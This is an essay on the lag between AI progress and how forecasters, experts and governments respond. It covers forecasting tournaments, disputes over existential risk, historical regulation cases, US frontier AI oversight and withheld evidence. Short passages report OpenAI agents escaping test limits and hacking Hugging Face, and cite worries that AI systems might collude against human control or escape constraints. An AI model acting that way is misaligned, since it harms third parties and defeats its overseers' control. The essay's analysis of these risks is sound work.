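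Some questions also remain open however quickly AI improves. Whether companies will build agents is settled once they build them, but the clearest evidence that people cannot control a much more capable system might come only after they have lost control of it. Until then, scientists have to reason from weaker systems, and their forecasts differ widely because they can reasonably disagree about how well the comparison holds.

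### A trial without a comparison group

METR's trials of AI coding tools show how fast change can remove the kind of evidence scientists trust most. Both trials needed programmers willing to do a random half of their tasks without AI, but by the second trial many avoided this by not taking part or by not submitting some of their tasks.

Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 40% on half of all tasks and saves nothing on the rest, for an average saving of 20%. If programmers withhold from a trial three fifths of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving would be only about 11%. Repeating the trial with more people would reduce the random error but not this bias.

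Researchers have turned to designs that do not require anyone to give up AI. Demirer and colleagues compare each AI user with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users may use AI privately. A study by He and colleagues compares developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers whose AI use did not change. These methods are weaker than random assignment, since other things can change over a year and keen adopters may differ from everyone else. They also eventually run short of non-users. After the last model release in the study by He and colleagues, only 36 developers worked without AI, too few to tell with any precision whether the new model had helped.

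Papers published in mid-2026 still cite the 19% slowdown from METR's first trial, perhaps with good reason. That trial covered large, mature software projects. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The old result may therefore reflect the kind of project as well as the age of the tools. Separating the two is now difficult because it would require many programmers willing to work without AI.

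### Acting before experts agree

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a risk may grow too quickly for them to respond.

A rough calculation shows why the time to agreement matters. Let p be the chance that a danger is real, D the damage it would do each year until someone acts, T the number of years until the evidence is clear, and C the cost of a precaution that proves unnecessary. Waiting is then the cheaper choice if

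p × D × T < (1 − p) × C.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a suspected danger is real. If a year of damage would cost as much as the precaution, waiting is worthwhile as long as clear evidence arrives within nine years. If faster technology triples the yearly damage, the limit falls to three years. Scientists who need five years to agree would be fast enough in the first case but too slow in the second. The calculation requires comparing the damage with the cost of the precaution, which is hard to do for an existential catastrophe.

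The first full edition of the report, in January 2025, described ways to ease the dilemma. Developers or governments can decide in advance which test results would trigger which precautions, so that the debate does not have to wait for the evidence. They can also require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a system, which changes who bears the burden of delay. These methods depend on tests that can detect a danger before it does harm.

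Bengio's team also changed its schedule, because important developments in AI now come too quickly for a yearly report. It issued two interim updates in October and November 2025, before the second full edition in February 2026. Publishing every four months instead of once a year cuts the average age of the latest report from six months to two. The 2026 edition still describes evidence about risks as slower to appear than new capabilities, and it recommends combining several safeguards so that none has to work perfectly.

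*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that AI research has several ways to produce evidence and a few new ways to summarise it, but none to establish what the field accepts. It proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, try methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A formal process could at least help policymakers distinguish disputes about facts from disputes about values. But NeurIPS would have to recruit people to run it from the researchers who already review its papers, and it received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025.

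## Forecasts of AI progress and disagreement about its risks

Forecasts are a fairly direct measure of whether well-informed people keep up with a technology, because each gives a date and a number, so its error can eventually be measured. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. They also disagree about whether AI could kill a large part of humanity, and months of organised argument hardly changed their minds.

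### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the chances of various threats to humanity. Of these, 89 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. Participants discussed their reasons in teams and could earn money by persuading others. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results. The table shows median estimates. The expert estimates in the last row come from AI experts only.

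| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Humans go extinct | 6% | 1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

People with low estimates of AI risk stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to hunt. They also remembered decades of exaggerated claims about AI. People with high estimates pointed to rapid recent progress, to engineered diseases, and to the pressure to put efficient AI systems in charge of important things.

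Disagreement about when advanced AI would arrive explains only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, though only about twenty experts replied. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. The two groups were closer on what to do. When asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing such risks, both gave AI the largest share.

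Four months of discussion barely reduced the groups' disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

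Some participants gave more ordinary explanations. The debate took place in written comments, and one participant often waited more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament's results may therefore partly reflect a poor format for changing minds.

The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of a question can also change the estimates greatly. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people were asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds.

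### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

One of the tournament's questions was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. As single forecasts, these would score

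(1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 and (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84.

If the event had not happened, they would have scored about 0.0005 and 0.007, and being more doubtful would have improved the superforecasters' score slightly. Because the event did happen, being more doubtful made their score much worse.

If an event's true chance is q, someone who forecasts p can expect an average score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second part does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best on average by stating what they believe. The formula also shows why one result is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Over many similar questions, a forecast of 2.3% would score better than one of 8.6% if such events happened less than about one time in 18.

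Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the tournament instead rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe. But someone can understand a group's opinions well and still share its mistakes, and superforecasters may simply know each other's views from years of forecasting together.

### What the forecasters got wrong

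By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the AI results that later occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute confirms this widely repeated figure, but it is an average over just four results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
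| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same rapid progress in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

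The same people were too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50. It actually cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. Individuals in both groups did not beat a simple rule that continues the current trend, or one that predicts no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

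Collective forecasts have a better record on everyday subjects. The EconoTimes article *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions, in which events generally happened about as often as predicted. Forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions that had resolved had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, from AI or anything else. Trusting the most accurate forecasters so far would therefore do little to settle the dispute about catastrophe.

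### Do forecasts still run late?

Forecasters have raised their expectations since then, but progress has often exceeded the new ones too. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026, mathematicians proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of AI. If the experts had thought every year equally likely, their forecast would have implied less than a 10% chance of this happening so soon.

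The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports another survey. The median expert predicted that the top score on a coding benchmark in 2030 would be 33%, and a model reached that level soon after the survey closed.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks later, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

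The same experts did not expect the record to reach eight hours until 2030. The record was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and it would reach eight around September 2027 even if it doubled only once a year. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may not have compared their answers to the two questions. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, so on this question the experts were the more cautious group instead.

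This evidence is biased because early results make forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. If someone predicts that AI will reach a certain score in 2030, a new model can show at any time that the forecast was too pessimistic, but nobody can be sure it was too optimistic until 2030. Even so, the short-term forecasts about AI were too low more often than this bias would easily explain, and none of the examples above were too high.

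In surveys, AI researchers' forecasts changed substantially at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The combined forecast of researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that, by 2061, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was only one year earlier, 2060, in the 2022 survey, but it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, according to Grace and colleagues (2024) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

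But the researchers' answers also depended on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast was 2116, 69 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap that large is hard to defend. It is far larger than the thirteen-year revision that people usually cite as evidence of learning.

The wording of one of the panel's results led many readers to think at first that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description from a list of three. Someone could expect 23% of the panel to choose it and still be certain that progress would not be rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected this in *Introducing LEAP* after a reader objected.

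### Forecasts of catastrophe, by people and by machines

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, with a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

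The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked four leading AI models a similar question and published their answers in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The table shows medians.

| AI catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, no assumption | Experts, rapid progress | AI models, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
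| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen next, with some expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

AI models can update a forecast every day, which might remove much of the lag in human surveys. On ordinary questions, they are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals finished slightly ahead, by a margin that could easily be due to chance, after winning clearly a year earlier.

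It is less certain how well this skill carries over to other kinds of questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, as an open problem. Most decisions about AI policy depend on conditional forecasts. Forecasts of catastrophes have no track record to check, whether they come from people or machines. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so asking AI has not ended the disagreement.

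### Why discussion need not produce agreement

Two people can interpret evidence in the same way and still see their estimates move further apart. Suppose one puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% and the other at 3%, as the groups in the tournament did. Both then see evidence they consider ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by ten. Their estimates rise to 3.7% and 24%, and the gap between them grows from less than three percentage points to about twenty. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely, their estimates would reach 79% and 97%, and they would probably agree on what to do, but evidence that strong may appear only when it is too late to be useful.

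People have different starting points partly because they use different methods. Some ask how often new technologies have wiped out a species like ours, which has never happened. Others ask what would follow if machines became more capable than people, and consider the historical record irrelevant. Both methods are reasonable, and neither group can prove that the other should switch.

People also disagree about what should count as evidence. In a September 2026 essay, the historian Nils Gilman argued that society lacks shared standards for judging claims about the future. Scientists agree on how to criticise an experiment, but when people judge a scenario set in 2050, some want a track record, others want a detailed mechanism, and others reject the whole exercise as speculation. Strengthening an argument will not persuade people if it is not the kind they accept.

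*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026, in order to find where optimists and pessimists disagree. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The study also compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other.

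The models then identified the speakers' basic disagreements, those that would remain if they settled everything else. The table compares these with the distribution expected if people disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

| Basic disagreements about existential risk | Found | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
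| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. Their disagreement is typical in that both regard extinction as unacceptable but they make different predictions. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good AI systems to limit the damage done by bad ones, while Yampolskiy expects that a single failure could be final. Disagreements about values were more common in arguments about AI companions, where they made up about a third of the total, because the guests differed on whether a relationship with a machine is worth having.

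These results give some reason for hope, since researchers can test causal claims and check forecasts against later events. Neither method can settle a conflict of values. However, the guests on one technology podcast are an unusual group, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. The study also relied on AI models to fill in premises that speakers left unstated. Two human reviewers looked at 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objections to 196, which supports the accuracy of the extraction but not of the later sorting of disagreements.

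### Would danger be visible in advance?

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, examines a disagreement about what determines how quickly AI will change the world, which affects how people interpret almost all the other evidence. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expects the change to be gradual, because AI systems have to learn from mistakes in real organisations and people are slow to adopt them. He therefore expects dangers to appear first in weaker forms, which society can build defences against. If no warning comes, he thinks the most likely reason is that people failed to measure the right things.

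Ajeya Cotra fears that companies will use AI mainly to build better AI. A very capable system could then develop inside a company before the public had seen anything like it. She also doubts that society could rely on some AI systems to keep others in check, since the systems might work together against human control.

Two people who agree about the risk from AI can come to disagree after seeing the same evidence, even if both reason correctly. Suppose both think there is a 10% chance that AI will become catastrophically dangerous. One believes that such a danger would have an 80% chance of producing clear warning signs by now, and the other believes 20%. Both assume that harmless AI would never produce such signs. If none have appeared, the first person's estimate should fall to 2.2%, and the second's only to 8.2%.

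Narayanan objects to the second position. He says that if a danger gives no measurable sign before it strikes, the case for burdensome precautions has the same structure as a warning that aliens might land tomorrow. This is a fair objection to vague claims, although a danger can be real even if it is hard to measure. Cotra replies with a measurable example, asking what Narayanan would think if AI companies' internal records showed AI systems leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He says this would substantially change his views, and he supports making companies more open about such things.

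Cotra and Narayanan have more trouble agreeing on a response. Cotra asks about a trial in which AI could guide high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would rather tighten controls on the materials than pause AI development, though he could accept some kind of pause if the evidence were compelling and the pause would keep the ability away from attackers. Two people may therefore find it easier to agree on what to watch than on how likely a disaster is or what to do about it.

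### Official opinion in autumn 2026

US President Donald Trump's tone on AI risk changed within weeks in 2026. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later, he set up an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

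In early November, Reuters quoted Trump in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. According to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

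That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced AI models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

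Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) gives a way to tell whether changes in people's stated probabilities reflect learning or noise. It measures a person's uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. If people learn correctly, the squared changes in their estimates should, on average, add up to the fall in their uncertainty. Someone who goes from 10% to 50% and back to 10% has squared changes of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, but is as uncertain as before. A careful person may do this once, when the evidence points first one way and then the other, but someone who does it repeatedly is overreacting.

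Experts' answers also contain noise. In LEAP's surveys of summer 2025 and spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average rose, with 15% of the experts and superforecasters raising their rating by more than one point and 11% lowering theirs by more than one point. They had all lived through the same nine months of AI news. Some may have had good reasons to become less impressed, but many people's answers probably vary from one survey to the next without any new evidence.

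Neither Trump nor Qiushi gave a probability, so nobody can apply the test to them. Their words are also a poor guide to what they believe, because politicians and party journals write and speak for an audience. A president can privately take a risk seriously and still call it a hoax to reassure investors, or speak of guardrails to calm voters. Setting up a task force is better evidence of a change than a remark, since it commits people and money. Trump's statement of 19 November was still close to his earlier position on regulation, so the clearest change was in whether he would publicly admit that the risks exist.

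The Qiushi essay probably reflects more than one person's mood, because officials use such a journal to learn which views the party accepts, but it is still only one essay. The evidence of learning in either country would be stronger if an official named the observation that changed their mind and kept the new view when it became inconvenient.

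## How governments learn about a technology and respond

To respond to a danger, a government has to find out about it, enough influential people have to agree that it is real, someone has to decide what to do, and agencies and companies have to carry out the decision. The government's lag is roughly the total time these four steps take, though they often overlap.

Speeding up one step helps little if another takes most of the time. If the steps take one, two, one and eight years, a government that finds out twice as fast cuts the total only from twelve years to eleven and a half.

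### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The time a government has between these two points depends on how fast the technology spreads. Suppose its effects become clear after three years of use. If businesses take ten years to become dependent on it, the government has seven years in which it knows enough to act and can still do so easily. If businesses become dependent within two years, the government has no such period.

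The American legal scholar Gary Marchant wrote in 2011 about the "pacing problem", the growing gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law. He gave two reasons. Legislators write laws for the technology of their day, and legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower. Yang and Sandberg list this gap among the weaknesses that expose societies to many kinds of risk.

Faster lawmaking could solve the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because even the fastest government can't respond to effects that nobody has seen. Early rules can also be wrong. In 1865 the British Parliament required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, at first with a red flag, and it didn't exempt light cars until 1896. A new technology doesn't always need a new law, since fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI.

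Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to reverse. For example, a company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall the model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Ozone, 1974 to 1996

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Yang and Sandberg call the scientists around Molina, Rowland and Paul Crutzen a committed minority, meaning a few people hardly swayed by others' opinions. In one experiment Yang and Sandberg cite, such a minority could overturn a group's conventions once it made up about 25% of the group. The ozone scientists were a far smaller share of any population, so they had to work through scientific societies and international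 organisations.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but agreement on the size of the danger then weakened. As chemists improved their measurements, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. A year later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them.

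In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. It was clear by then that ozone was disappearing, but researchers did not announce the measurements that firmly tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs until about two weeks later.

The first version of the treaty required only a 50% cut. But it also required members to review the science at least every four years, and it let them tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote without negotiating a new treaty. By 1992 the members had agreed that rich countries would stop making CFCs by 1996, with a few exceptions. The treaty was close to what Collingridge recommended, because its members could correct a first decision that turned out to be too weak.

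About 22 years passed between the warning and the end of production in rich countries. Establishing the facts and agreeing on them took about eleven years, deciding what to do took a little over two, and carrying out the decision took more than eight. Even complete early agreement would have left much of the delay. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover only in the 2060s, so the harm will also outlast the response.

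### Autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision about each one. Governments took up the subject at a UN arms conference in Geneva in 2013. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules, the Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

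This delay is mostly due to governments wanting different things, and little of it is due to ignorance. The governments that resist binding rules know a good deal about these weapons, and some are building them. Better evidence might still change a few minds.

The conference also decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text. If each of 125 governments had an independent 99% chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only 28% of the time. For 24 governments the figure is 79%. Real governments influence each other, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the odds fall as the number of governments grows. The Montreal Protocol avoided the problem by taking effect once eleven governments had ratified it, provided they accounted for two thirds of the world's CFC use.

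A smaller group can also move faster in arms control. In October 1996, after the Geneva conference had failed to ban landmines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a treaty outside the conference, and they signed one 14 months later. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Their absence matters less for a weapon that many small armies use than for one developed mainly by the most advanced militaries.

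### Frontier AI in the United States, 2026

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created the basic structure for workable oversight but failed to make it mandatory. Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass accountability in the courts. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about whether developers would gain enough from taking part.

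The government soon went beyond voluntary measures. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement, but Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice.

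Congress has moved more slowly. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before the release of an advanced model |
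| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three is law. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If AI progress has doubled in speed, as one estimate suggests, those 18 months would bring as much change as three years did before.

### When the evidence is hidden

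That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached it. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

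The main published measurement is an index of test scores for Anthropic's models, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can check only the weaker part of the case. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. Publishing the redacted material might not have settled the question, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

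On 4 December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report, while broadly agreeing with METR's conclusions. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that although commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material, it doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

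Byrne's distinction is sound, because the risk Anthropic describes comes from competitors reading the evidence. A confidential copy could still leak, and members of Parliament would need expert help to interpret it. But with that copy, the committee could judge the danger for itself instead of relying on METR and Anthropic.

Secrecy lengthens the first step, finding out, and makes the second, agreeing, harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump. With unreleased models included, this argument fails. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

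Hidden data were only part of the reason the estimate surprised people. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for some time, and that a document Anthropic published about six weeks earlier had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. METR's own staff had not expected much acceleration. Some of the lag therefore came from disbelief, which is understandable when the companies making a claim also sell the product. Independent access to the evidence could reduce that disbelief.

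An outside check can itself come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and adds that they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks after that date. A government has less time to prepare when outsiders learn of an early warning this late, even if the warning is correct.

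Governments also keep information secret. In October, Conner wrote that the US administration had still not published its testing framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether companies may share their models with other governments. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to the Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some details of the tests could help a company or an attacker evade them, but a list of the kinds of models covered seems less likely to. Without that list, legislators cannot tell which gaps their bills need to fill.

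Officials may also learn late about accidents inside companies. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In September the chair of another parliamentary committee wrote to the minister for AI, describing the incident as widely reported and asking which reporting requirements existed (House of Commons, 2026). Later that month the minister, Narayan (2026), told Byrne's committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The British government had heard of the danger by then but had not decided what to do.

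Officials can also miss evidence when they receive too much of it. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe government as a loop in which citizens send information, institutions process it, and decisions go back to the public. A million polite, well-argued letters written with AI could overwhelm an agency even if none of them is false. Officials often treat length and polish as signs of how much people care, but AI lets people write long, polished letters with little effort. Peer reviewers face the same problem, but an agency cannot easily limit how many letters citizens send. The paper acknowledges that easier communication could also make new kinds of institutions possible, and an agency could use AI to sort the letters.

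### Cryptography, December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to the companies, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

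The government had already responded publicly on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the new standards. The NSA release, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies backed the call almost immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to switch their own systems in several years, moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

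Collecting data now and reading it later makes delay more costly than it looks. Suppose messages have to stay secret for x years and the switch to new cryptography takes y years. A message sent just before the switch is complete has to stay secret until x + y years from now, so it is safe only if attackers need longer than that to break the old system:

time until attackers succeed > x + y.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that another executive order, earlier in 2026, had moved the deadline for US federal agencies to adopt quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030. If messages sent just before the deadline must stay secret for ten years, the old encryption has to remain unbroken until 2040 instead of 2045, but the earlier switch cannot protect anything an adversary has already copied.

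Anthropic had been more open about earlier discoveries. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them gave attackers little help. Attackers might have been able to use the details of what it found in December.

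The December response was fast compared with the other cases, but outsiders cannot tell exactly how fast. The companies say they informed the government "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. The public dates cover only the decision and the announcement. Carrying out the decision will take longer, because operators have to find every place where they use the old cryptography, and some of their equipment cannot be updated. An industry executive told Otto that the switch would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff.

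### What fast responses have in common

Three conditions seem to help: clear evidence, few decision makers and a ready substitute.

| Response | Evidence | Decision makers | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty, two years after the hole | Ozone loss clear, cause less so | 24 countries at first | In development |
| Cryptography, within months at most | Mathematical, so experts can check it | One government and a few large companies | Standards already published |
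| Withdrawal of two AI models, June 2026 | Unpublished | One department | Older models |
| Autonomous weapons, 13 years to start drafting | Disputed | Every member of the conference | None that all sides accept |

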